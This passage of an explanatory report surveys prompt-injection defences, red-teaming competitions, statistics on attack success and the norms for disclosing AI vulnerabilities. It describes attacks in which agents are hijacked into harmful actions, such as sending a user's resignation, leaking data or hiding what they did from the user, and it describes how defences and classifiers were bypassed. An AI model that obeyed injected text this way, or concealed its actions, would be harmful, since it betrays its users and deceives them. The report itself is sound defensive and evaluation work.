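| TAP (writes ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (writes ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
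| Beam Search (adds random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training nearly eliminated attacks that used random-looking text, even with the unfamiliar tool. It helped much less against attacks in ordinary language, and it hardly helped against the strongest method when the tool was unfamiliar. Shi and colleagues suspect this is partly because Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model. They found that a model that follows instructions better can be easier to attack, because it also follows the attacker's instructions better. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the training.

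A simple warning at the end of the prompt, telling the model not to reveal private information, did more against the strongest attack. It held the attack's success rate to 10.8% on the older Gemini 2.0 without any adversarial training, and to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But the warning can interfere when a user wants the assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

Google reports no noticeable loss of ability on other tasks. Its main public evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. That is reassuring about general quality, but the leaderboard doesn't test whether an agent now ignores instructions in documents even when its user wants them followed.

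OpenAI put more of its effort into finding new attacks. Its Atlas browser has an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack this agent. The attacking model writes an injection, and a simulator shows it how the agent would respond, including reasoning that OpenAI hides from the public. The attacking model can then revise the injection and try again several times. Reinforcement learning rewards it when an attack succeeds.

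OpenAI says this attacker found strategies that had not come up in outside reports or in its own tests with people. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks like these and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025. It also used the findings to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. The post doesn't give attack success rates from before and after these changes, so readers can't tell how much they helped.

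### Results for models released in 2026

Anthropic does publish such figures, in the system cards that report the abilities and safety tests of each new model. The card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, includes a test of browser agents with 129 scenarios that the company kept out of training. Professional testers wrote the attacks, and each scenario allowed ten attempts:

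| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0 |

(These are the results with extended reasoning switched on.)

In auto mode, probes check what the agent reads and a classifier checks what it is about to do, so an attacker has to get past both. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which is an excellent result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2% of scenarios. The figures without safeguards are for finished models, so they don't show how much of the gain came from training on attacks and how much from other changes.

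Agents that operate a whole computer have also quickly become harder to attack. VentureBeat reported that attackers who had 200 tries against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 78.6% of the time, and 57.1% of the time with safeguards on. In July, attackers with 200 tries per scenario broke Opus 5 in one of 14 scenarios. The tests may differ in their details, but that is unlikely to fully explain such a large gap.

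Anthropic tested its models as coding agents with an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 0.56% against Opus 5, and 0.18% against Opus 5 with probes. These figures probably overstate Opus 5's robustness somewhat, because the attacker had practised on earlier models.

A benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers allows some comparison between companies. It contains 1,130 injections that had worked well across several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, though it tested Claude without extra safeguards and the other models as their makers offer them to the public. In a different Gray Swan test about eight months earlier, the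 attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

### Whether the training reaches the flaw

The main objection is that a model trained on attacks learns to recognise those attacks but still can't reliably tell instructions from data. Google's own results are the best evidence for this. Shi and colleagues took 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The injections worked 92% of the time on that model and only 18% of the time on the retrained Gemini 2.5. That drop alone would have made the new model look far safer than it was, because an attack that adapted to it still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario.

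A more recent example is Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reported in June 2026 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection from Gray Swan. A month later, attacks in the browser test succeeded in more than half of the scenarios when the model had no safeguards. Resistance to one collection of attacks in one kind of product evidently doesn't guarantee much resistance to other attacks in other products. Anthropic has since retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models scored so well that the results no longer distinguished between them.

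Training on known attacks gives some protection against new ones. Peng and colleagues' classifier blocked most altered versions of the strategies it had learned. Gemini resisted random-looking attacks delivered through a tool it had not trained on, and Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in browser scenarios that were new to both. Training seems to generalise to attacks that resemble the old ones, but less reliably to those from an attacker who searches for something different. This fits the view that training makes the underlying confusion harder to exploit but does not remove it.

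The developers mostly concede that training alone won't stop every attack. Shi and colleagues write that nobody can list every possible attack and that training must be one layer among several. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online fraud, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The developers argue that training still makes attacks slower and more expensive, and that a company with full access to its own model can find many weaknesses before outsiders do.

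How much it helps to make attacks harder to find depends on the attack. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs many good answers and may give themselves away while looking for a jailbreak, so an extra hundred hours of work is a real obstacle. But an attacker can write a prompt injection once and place it on a web page that thousands of agents will read. Google's automated attackers developed a very effective injection against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10. Even if training multiplied that cost by a thousand, an attacker might reasonably pay $10,000 for access to enough mailboxes.

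For this reason OpenAI also limits what an agent can do once someone has fooled it. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer trains the worker to recognise dishonest customers but expects some to succeed anyway, so the payment system caps how much any one customer can receive.

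## Testing whether a fix holds

Engineers usually start testing a fix by repeating the reported attack. Blocking that attack shows fairly little, because variants of it may still work. OpenAI's first filter for repeated words would have passed this test, but Dropbox got around it within days.

A useless fix can also look good by luck, since a model may respond differently each time. Suppose a planted email took over an assistant in 70% of attempts before the fix. If the attack then failed five times in a row, that would be good evidence of a change, because a useless fix would produce that result only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). But if the attack had originally worked in only 10% of attempts, it would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time even if the fix did nothing (0.9²⁰).

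### The order of tests

It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first, since a fix that fails one of them isn't worth the time of skilled attackers:

1. Engineers repeat the original attack on the old and new versions, often enough to rule out luck.
2. They try variants with the same cause. For an email assistant, they might change the wording or language, move the planted text from an email to a shared document, or aim it at a different tool.
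3. Skilled people who know how the fix works try to defeat it, with automated tools to help them.
4. Engineers check normal tasks, such as whether the assistant will still forward an invoice when its user asks.
5. They keep all these tests and run them again whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. Programmers call this regression testing.

To test the variants, engineers need to know every route by which an outsider's text can reach the agent. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Google that searches for these routes. It lists the agent's tools and data sources, then sends the agent realistic requests that make it read from each one. When it finds a route that lets planted instructions through, it temporarily blocks that route so the search moves on to others. Testing the model by itself would miss these routes, because they depend on what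 the company has connected to it.

Developers can easily neglect regression tests when the fix itself hasn't changed, but a new model can behave very differently. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded about 30 times as often on Claude Mythos 5 as on Claude Sonnet 5, so a developer who replaced Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5 could have lost most of their protection without changing any of their own code. Settings can also affect attack success rates: Anthropic found that switching off extended reasoning cut the rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 17.8%, but slightly raised it against Opus 5, from 3.7% to 4.3%.

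### Repairs that pass only some of the tests

To measure how often a plausible repair actually fixes the flaw, Ma and colleagues started with the 41 open-source flaws in which a language model has to act. For each one, they took the published exploit and wrote variants with the same cause, keeping only those that worked on the vulnerable version of the program and failed on the version its developers had fixed. They also collected tests of the program's normal features. They did the same for the 75 flaws in language-model software that need no action from the model, bringing the total to 429 security tests and 411 functionality tests.

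The team gave the flaws to five automated repair tools, each paired with four models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A repair counted only if the program built correctly, blocked every attack and passed every functionality test. On average, the 20 pairings repaired 25.8% of the flaws that involve a model's action. The best pairing repaired 22 of the 41.

That average is 10.8 percentage points below the same pairings' average on the other flaws in language-model software. The paper once describes this as the gap with conventional vulnerabilities, but elsewhere it gives a separate gap of 15.5 points for conventional software. The 10.8 figure is more reliable because the same pairings attempted both sets. The 15.5 figure matches the result of comparing all 20 pairings with the seven leaderboard scores the paper lists, most of which come from tests of general bug fixing.

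Some of the 10.8-point gap may come from other differences between the two sets of flaws. When the researchers adjusted for factors such as programming language or severity one at a time, the odds of a correct repair were still 40–44% lower for flaws that involve a model's action. The odds were only 22% lower when they adjusted for all the factors together.

Ma and colleagues also write that 72.3% of the generated patches passed only the security tests or only the functionality tests. The counts in the paper show that this figure leaves out successful repairs. The tools failed 571 times and produced a patch in 469 of those failures. Of these patches, 219 kept the program working but left at least one version of the attack open, and 120 stopped the attacks but broke a normal feature. Those 339 patches are 72.3% of the 469. Including the 201 successful repairs in the total lowers the share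 to about half.

Two of the failed repairs show how this happens. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data, let a model write database queries, which an attacker could use to create files on the host computer. A repair tool blocked queries that contained dangerous keywords, but this also blocked harmless queries that used a keyword such as "attach" as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead made the database refuse the dangerous operation, however the query was worded. In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, a repair tool made web code harmless on the route that messages normally take to the screen. This stopped three variants of the attack, but another type of message took a different route and bypassed this step. The developers instead cleaned every message at the point of display.

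These tests used prepared malicious outputs instead of running a live model, so they are easy to repeat and suitable for checking repairs to the code around a model. A defence that depends on the model's own behaviour needs to be tested against an attacker who can respond to it.

### Twelve defences against a stronger attacker

The best-known test of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically measured with a fixed list of known attacks or with a general-purpose automated attack not adjusted to the defence.

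The team used three kinds of automated attack, all of which improve their attempts based on the system's responses, and an online contest with more than 500 human attackers. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. They used the original papers' tests where they could and checked successful attacks by hand, because automated graders can be fooled too.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
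|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96–100% |
| Separate classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% for MELON |

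Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, and the reported rate for Meta SecAlign had been 2%. MELON depends partly on secrecy, but attackers who knew nothing about it still succeeded 76% of the time. Human attackers did better than the automated search, succeeding between them in all of a selected set of cases, compared with 69% for the search.

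These figures don't mean that a criminal would get past a real product nine times out of ten. The researchers allowed a great deal of computing because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. When they attacked the classifiers, the attacker could also see each classifier's confidence score, which a company can hide. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. But their results show that the original near-zero rates were very weak evidence of how a defence would fare against someone trying to defeat it.

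Later researchers mostly accept this criticism, though the measured effect of adaptive attacks varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for agents. On one small open model, the average success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacker could adapt. On another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. These increases are large but much smaller than those in the 2025 study.

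Other researchers have narrowed their claims. *RAISED* (2026) presents a way of training agents against prompt injection and claims robustness only to fixed attacks. The team also tried an automated adaptive attack, but in most cases it never succeeded, so it had no successful attempts to learn from. They left these runs out of their results because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

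Defences that don't depend on the model's judgement may hold up better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary code to check each answer before the user saw it, and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This was probably an easy case for such a check, since the testers had planted the secrets and could write the code to look for them.

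Designs such as CaMeL, which restrict an agent's actions with fixed rules, need adaptive tests as well. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing against an attacker who knows the rules and can try to fake the labels that record where data came from, or persuade the user to approve a harmful action. Testers would also measure how much useful work the agent still completes and how often it asks for approval, because a system that asked for approval of every action could otherwise get an excellent security score.

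### What public competitions found

Few companies can employ hundreds of skilled attackers, so AI developers and government institutes have sponsored public competitions. The security company Gray Swan ran one in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against each of the 22 models.

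The organisers then chose 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Most of the models failed within ten tries in nearly every setting. These included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which weren't in the competition, so the attackers had no chance to practise on them.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later Gray Swan competition with a harder goal. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and then gave its user an answer that showed no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

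The organisers re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models to see which ones transferred. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. But none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on well-defended models exploit something basic about how models follow instructions, whereas simpler attacks are enough for weaker models. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 44 attacks and because participants could adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition. However, the same pattern appeared in the 2025 competition.

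Companies should test a fix with attacks that have beaten the most robust models available, because attacks collected from weak models will make almost any good model look safe. They should also use attacks that worked on other kinds of product. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a 2026 competition with 1,433 winning attacks, many of which were not specific to one line of work. For instance, a method that fooled an agent approving expenses was essentially the same as one that fooled an agent ordering industrial supplies.

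### Reading an attack success rate

The same competition can produce very different success rates depending on what the organisers count. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in only 0.5% of attempts, but they broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The 35% is more relevant to a company that wants to know whether a determined attacker could succeed, though it also depends on how many people tried and for how long.

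Anthropic's second classifier system, which screens Claude's conversations for help with weapons, has one of the lowest published rates of successful attacks. Anthropic reports that attackers made 198,000 attempts in more than 1,700 hours of testing and found one high-risk vulnerability, a rate of about five per million attempts. With only one success, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 28 per million, even if we treat every attempt as independent.

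The attempts probably weren't independent. The testers averaged almost two a minute, so many must have been small changes to earlier attempts or the work of automated tools. One serious vulnerability per 1,700 hours is therefore a more useful way to state the result. That is still impressive, but 1,700 hours is less than a year's work for one person, and an organised group could put in that much time.

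If a test finds no successful attacks, the true success rate may still be above zero. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. This is about 1% for 300 attempts, and 3/n is a good approximation for larger tests.

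An attack that succeeds 1% of the time is still dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A product with this 1% failure rate could pass 300 trials without a failure, and an attacker with 100 tries would still be more likely than not to succeed.

But real attackers don't pick their attempts at random, so these calculations can be wrong in either direction. They can overstate the danger because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. If half of an agent's tasks are impossible to attack and attacks on the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on each task would break only about 43% of the tasks, not the 63% that the average implies.

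Measured success rates also rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if attempts were independent. In the Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5 reported by The Decoder, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. With independent attempts, the rate would have reached 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but it was 33.6% and 63%. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a rate of 3.1% for one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol. Independent attempts would give about 38% after 15 tries, but the rate in the test was 20%.

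A low average success rate can also understate the danger, because it includes the failures of beginners and the early failures of experts. Someone who finds an attack that works can reuse it and share it with others. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Anyone with such an attack on Opus 4.5 could therefore expect it to work about half the time or more, even though the competition's overall success rate was 0.5%.

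In a public challenge in 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. The formula above would put the true success rate below 0.05%, but only for attacks like those people chose to send. Someone with a valuable new method has little reason to reveal it in a public challenge. Willison (2026) took the result as a sign that training has made these attacks much harder, but still wouldn't use such an assistant where an injection could do irreversible damage.

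### Signs of a weak test

The most obvious weakness in a test is reliance on a fixed set of attacks, which becomes more misleading as models improve. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated jailbreak. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers, which a test using only fixed methods would have missed. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly argues for updating tests constantly.

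An adaptive attacker can also be too weak, so a report should state how many tries the attacker had and how capable it was. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget. The researchers also compared two automated attackers on 80 scenarios from an agent benchmark. An existing tool succeeded in two scenarios, while their own succeeded in six, with at most 25 queries for each. These numbers are too small to show how much better the new attacker is, but a company that had used only the older tool would have missed several working attacks.

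Some tests don't measure false alarms or lost usefulness, which can make a bad defence look excellent. An assistant that ignores every document, for example, will never follow instructions injected into one. *MINE* (2026) compared several defences on questions about documents that contained an injection. MELON and another defence kept the attack success rate low, but only by discarding the text needed to answer the question. On one set of documents, MELON's accuracy fell to 9.8% and the other defence's to 6.2%. The paper promotes a rival defence, so its authors had a reason to look for this weakness, but it still matters to anyone choosing a defence.

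A result for a model may not apply to the product built around it. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. A product can also be safer than the model alone. When Anthropic tested Claude for Chrome, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 by itself, 7.6% with the company's old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Without testing the model by itself, Anthropic could easily have credited the old safeguards with protection that came almost entirely from the model.

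Companies that build on someone else's model need to be especially careful when relying on its published test results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the browser test in which every attack on Opus 5 failed, but that result was for Anthropic's own software with its safeguards on. A developer who connects Opus 5 to a different browser and different tools has to test that setup separately.

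## Deciding what to publish and when

Developers can test their products only for flaws they know about, so someone has to make the flaws public. The company and the researcher have to decide when to publish, how much detail to give, whom to warn first and whether to request a CVE. Publication helps both those who can fix a flaw and those who want to exploit it. Which group gains more depends largely on who has to install the fix.

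### Who has to install the fix

A server-side fix reaches every user of a hosted product such as ChatGPT at once. Publishing the details afterwards puts none of those users at risk, though it may endanger users of another company's product that has the same flaw.

A flaw in an open-source library stays in every copy until its user installs a fixed version. Publishing the fix also reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. *SoK*, a review of AI's role in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites measurements in which automatic updates took 27 days to patch half of the vulnerable computers and manual updates took 41 days.

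Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer cannot recall it. The developer can release a version with better training, but people will keep running the old copies and the products they have built on them. Researchers who wait for a complete fix before publishing could therefore wait forever.

| System | Who applies the fix | When to publish | What a CVE adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted product | The provider | After the fix works for everyone | A public record, though customers have nothing to install |
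| Open-source library | Every developer who uses it | With the fix, but without a working exploit | Scanners can find vulnerable copies |
| Open model | Whoever runs a copy, if a safer version exists | No date is clearly safe, so the amount of detail matters more | Little, unless the flaw is in the code that runs the model |

Companies used to issue CVEs mostly for flaws that customers had to patch. In 2024 Microsoft said it would also issue them for critical flaws in its cloud services, and EchoLeak later got one.

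How much detail to publish is harder to decide for language models than for other software. Defenders need to know which versions have the flaw, what an attacker could gain and how to check that the fix is in place, while attackers mainly need a working example. An expert has usually needed some time to turn a description of an ordinary software flaw into an exploit. But a one-sentence description of a jailbreak strategy may be most of the attack, and a language model can write the rest.

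### What the model-stealing researchers held back

Carlini and colleagues published their method for copying a model's final layer but withheld some of their results. They tried the attack only on five OpenAI models, with prior permission, and deleted the data afterwards. To protect the two GPT-3.5 models, they did not copy the layer and, at OpenAI's request, left out the length of the internal list. They published the lengths for the three older models because OpenAI had retired them.

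The researchers warned every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also warned several popular services where the attack had failed, in case a variant worked. This was sensible because AI companies offer customers very similar interfaces, and a researcher outside a company can seldom tell which details determine whether an attack works.

Leaving out the number probably did little to protect OpenAI, because Finlayson and colleagues published their own estimate for a GPT-3.5 model within days. Carlini and colleagues helped more by waiting to publish until Google and OpenAI had changed their interfaces.

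### Whether software norms suit AI

Carlini and colleagues defend publishing the method by pointing out that the vulnerability exists whether or not they report it. They add that malicious people are likely to find simple attacks anyway, and cite Finlayson's independent discovery as evidence. Security researchers have long used the same arguments to defend disclosure.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against assuming that the reasoning for disclosing software flaws also applies to their field. They compare what attackers and defenders each gain from a publication. Attackers gain little if they would have made the discovery anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if an effective solution exists, they have the resources to find it, and they can spread it easily. Software flaws often meet these conditions,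 because a programmer can write a patch and distribute it over the internet. Some harms from AI don't meet them. For example, if a paper makes it easier to produce convincing fake news, no patch will protect the people who read that news.

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing mainly about research that people could misuse, not about flaws in products, but their conditions are useful for judging both. The first is whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Several people independently found the flaw in GitHub Copilot's settings and the leak through links in Claude. But such examples are a biased sample, because flaws that only one person reports don't attract the same attention. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held software flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within 90 days is only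 about 1.4%, so the argument that attackers would have found it anyway would be rather weak. AI tools may have greatly raised the rate since then.

The other conditions concern the fix, and whether they are met depends on where the flaw is. Companies could close the routes by which ChatGPT and Copilot leaked data, and restrict the interface settings that exposed part of a model. In those cases, publishing after the fix gave other companies useful information at little risk. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning applies better to flaws in the models themselves. OpenAI had 90 days' notice before the 2023 paper on extracting training data came out, but ChatGPT still tended to reveal memorised text after the fix. A jailbreak that works on several open models is worse still, because some of the people running them will never add a defence.

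It makes sense to publish the cause and consequences of a flaw whether or not a fix can reach the people at risk, but to withhold working attack inputs when it can't. Other researchers then can't reproduce the result to check it, though sharing the inputs privately with a few of them reduces this problem.

### A report that stayed open

A publication deadline gives a company a reason to act only if it minds the publicity. In *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), the security company Adversa AI describes telling xAI on 3 June 2026 that a malicious web page could make xAI's chatbot Grok leak a user's name, rough location and chat history. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix. Adversa AI wrote again on 4 and 10 August and got no reply. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa AI published its findings the next day, leaving out the inputs needed to carry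 out the attack.

Ars Technica (2026) reported that Grok was still leaking data when its article appeared. According to the software vendor Waxell (2026), SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, didn't respond to The Register's request for comment. So by late August, xAI had neither publicly explained the leak nor announced a fix.

xAI had dismissed similar reports before. In 2024 Rehberger spent several weeks answering the company's questions about ways to steal data through Grok, and xAI then closed all his reports as "Informational", as Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, records. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* adds that xAI saw no practical impact in one of them, although the leak had worked at the first attempt on three volunteers. Rehberger published because he had no other way to warn users.

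Adversa AI's decision to publish was reasonable, although it also had a commercial reason to do so, since it sells a product meant to stop such attacks. Once warned, users could keep private matters out of Grok or stop asking it to read unfamiliar pages. Adversa AI waited 78 days rather than the customary 90, but another 12 days would probably have made no difference because xAI had stopped answering.

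Adversa AI also published a related jailbreak for Google's Gemini without warning Google first, because Google's programme excludes jailbreaks. By August the method had become much less successful, for reasons Adversa AI couldn't determine. A company that excludes a type of finding from its programme gives up the chance to hear about it before publication.

### Whether embargoes still help

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date. It protects users as long as nobody else finds the flaw first. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, asked other maintainers on the oss-security mailing list whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with AI. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), he wrote that he was tempted to assume anyone else could easily find such flaws.

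He also worried that developers were using public language models to write fixes for secret flaws. The companies that run these models might train on the conversations and so reveal the flaws to other users. This risk seems small for short embargoes. Dahlman (2026) replied that the list allows embargoes of at most 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a model. Stanley later passed on a colleague's estimate that new data takes about six months to reach a public model.

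There is better evidence for the risk that someone else will find the same flaw. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), said that different groups were reporting the same flaws within the few days it took to merge a fix. Tarreau (2026), another kernel developer, was increasingly treating flaws found with AI as public. He argued that embargoes "now play against security". Allard (2026), who quoted this passage, thought embargoes had always been a poor idea.

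Tarreau releases fixes quickly and leaves unneeded details out of the accompanying notes. In a message quoted by Kroah-Hartman (2026), Yves-Alexis Perez objected that people who build on the software don't have time to examine every change in every project, so they can miss important security changes. This is a serious drawback because an attacker can have a language model read all the changes.

Stanley considered immediate publication for practical reasons. His teams were receiving so many reports that they kept breaking embargoes by accident, and a public report lets more people help with the fix. Some colleagues replied that searching with a model is slow and expensive, so others won't necessarily find a flaw soon just because a model found it once. Stanley decided to keep using embargoes, but only where necessary.

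Linux adopted a stricter rule. On 6 May, its creator, Linus Torvalds, proposed that any security bug found by AI should be public, as a message from Peisach (2026) shows. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that version 7.1 of the kernel added such a rule to its documentation. According to the kernel's *Security bugs*, anyone who used AI to find a bug must treat it as public. They should not publish the reproducer (the code or file that triggers the bug), but can say that they have one and send it privately if a maintainer asks.

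The team can still embargo other kernel flaws, but once a fix is ready, it will delay release for at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only to allow testing and a coordinated release. It doesn't require a CVE, since getting one could slow the work down. It also asks people not to contact the private mailing list for Linux distributors until the maintainers have accepted a fix. The first message to that list starts a separate countdown to publication, so writing too early could make the flaw public before a fix is available.

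The kernel's rule suits a project where many people look for flaws and many others can fix them. Coopersmith pointed out that the developers of several programs for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, had reached similar conclusions. A small library may have only one volunteer maintainer, and perhaps nobody else is looking for the flaw, so publishing it immediately could leave users exposed for weeks. The rule also doesn't suit a hosted assistant, because outsiders can't write the fix.

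### An embargo that broke

A flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, showed in October 2026 how difficult it has become to keep an embargo. The flaw let an attacker run code on a web server without an account. According to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), the security company Calif reported it on 11 August under an OpenAI programme. Another company, Wiz, reported it on 24 August, and on 18 September OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw with further ways to exploit it.

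The CVE identifiers leaked on 20 October. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day, and half an hour later Calif posted a video of the attack by mistake. The next morning the software company Chainguard, which had received the fix under embargo, released it to its customers more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said attackers were already exploiting the flaw. The PHP Foundation said it had found no working public exploit and accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo.

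Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued the day after the release that the reports of exploitation were unconvincing. But in November, Lbath and colleagues referred to attempts at exploitation before the embargo ended, and cited an account from Amazon's security team. That supports Lorenc's claim about attacks but doesn't settle whether he was right to act alone. Releasing the fix early protected Chainguard's customers, but it also let attackers study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it.

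Secrecy had failed in large disclosures before AI tools existed. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky coordinated a fix for a flaw in DNS and asked other researchers not to speculate about it in public. A security company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out. Each added participant makes a leak more likely. If every organisation had an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with ten organisations and 64% with fifty.

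AI also makes small leaks more dangerous. Moussouris said that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." According to Lorenc, one of the researchers mentioned an upcoming PHP flaw, and his team used a leading AI model to track down the same flaws that night.

### What happens after a fix comes out

Attackers can use a public fix to find the flaw before most users have installed the update. Lbath and colleagues describe tests in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview used public fixes to write exploits for web browser engines within hours. GLM 5.3, an open model, developed attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser using only information available when each release came out. Organisations are slow to update. In 2025, they had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to a Verizon report cited by Lbath and colleagues.

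Public data doesn't yet show attacks getting faster. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Among those added within 90 days of their CVE record being published, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, and 24% to 30% were in the catalogue by the day the record was published. Neither figure shows a trend. Public exploit code appeared after a median of five days in 2026, slightly later than in previous years.

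Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be keeping up, or that attackers may not yet be using AI widely or in ways the catalogue records. The data fit both explanations. The demonstrations are still a good reason to shorten the time between releasing a fix and installing it. Ending all embargoes would not shorten that time, and it would often expose users before a fix exists. Server-side fixes largely avoid this delay if the provider applies them to every version of the product.

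### How a finding reaches other defenders

When a vulnerability is found in a software library, much of the response can be automated. The maintainer publishes an advisory listing the vulnerable versions and the repaired one. Scanners compare the versions listed in the CVE record with the software a company has installed, and some tools then propose the update. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which developers accepted 65% of such security updates, and only 3% of the updates stopped the software from building.

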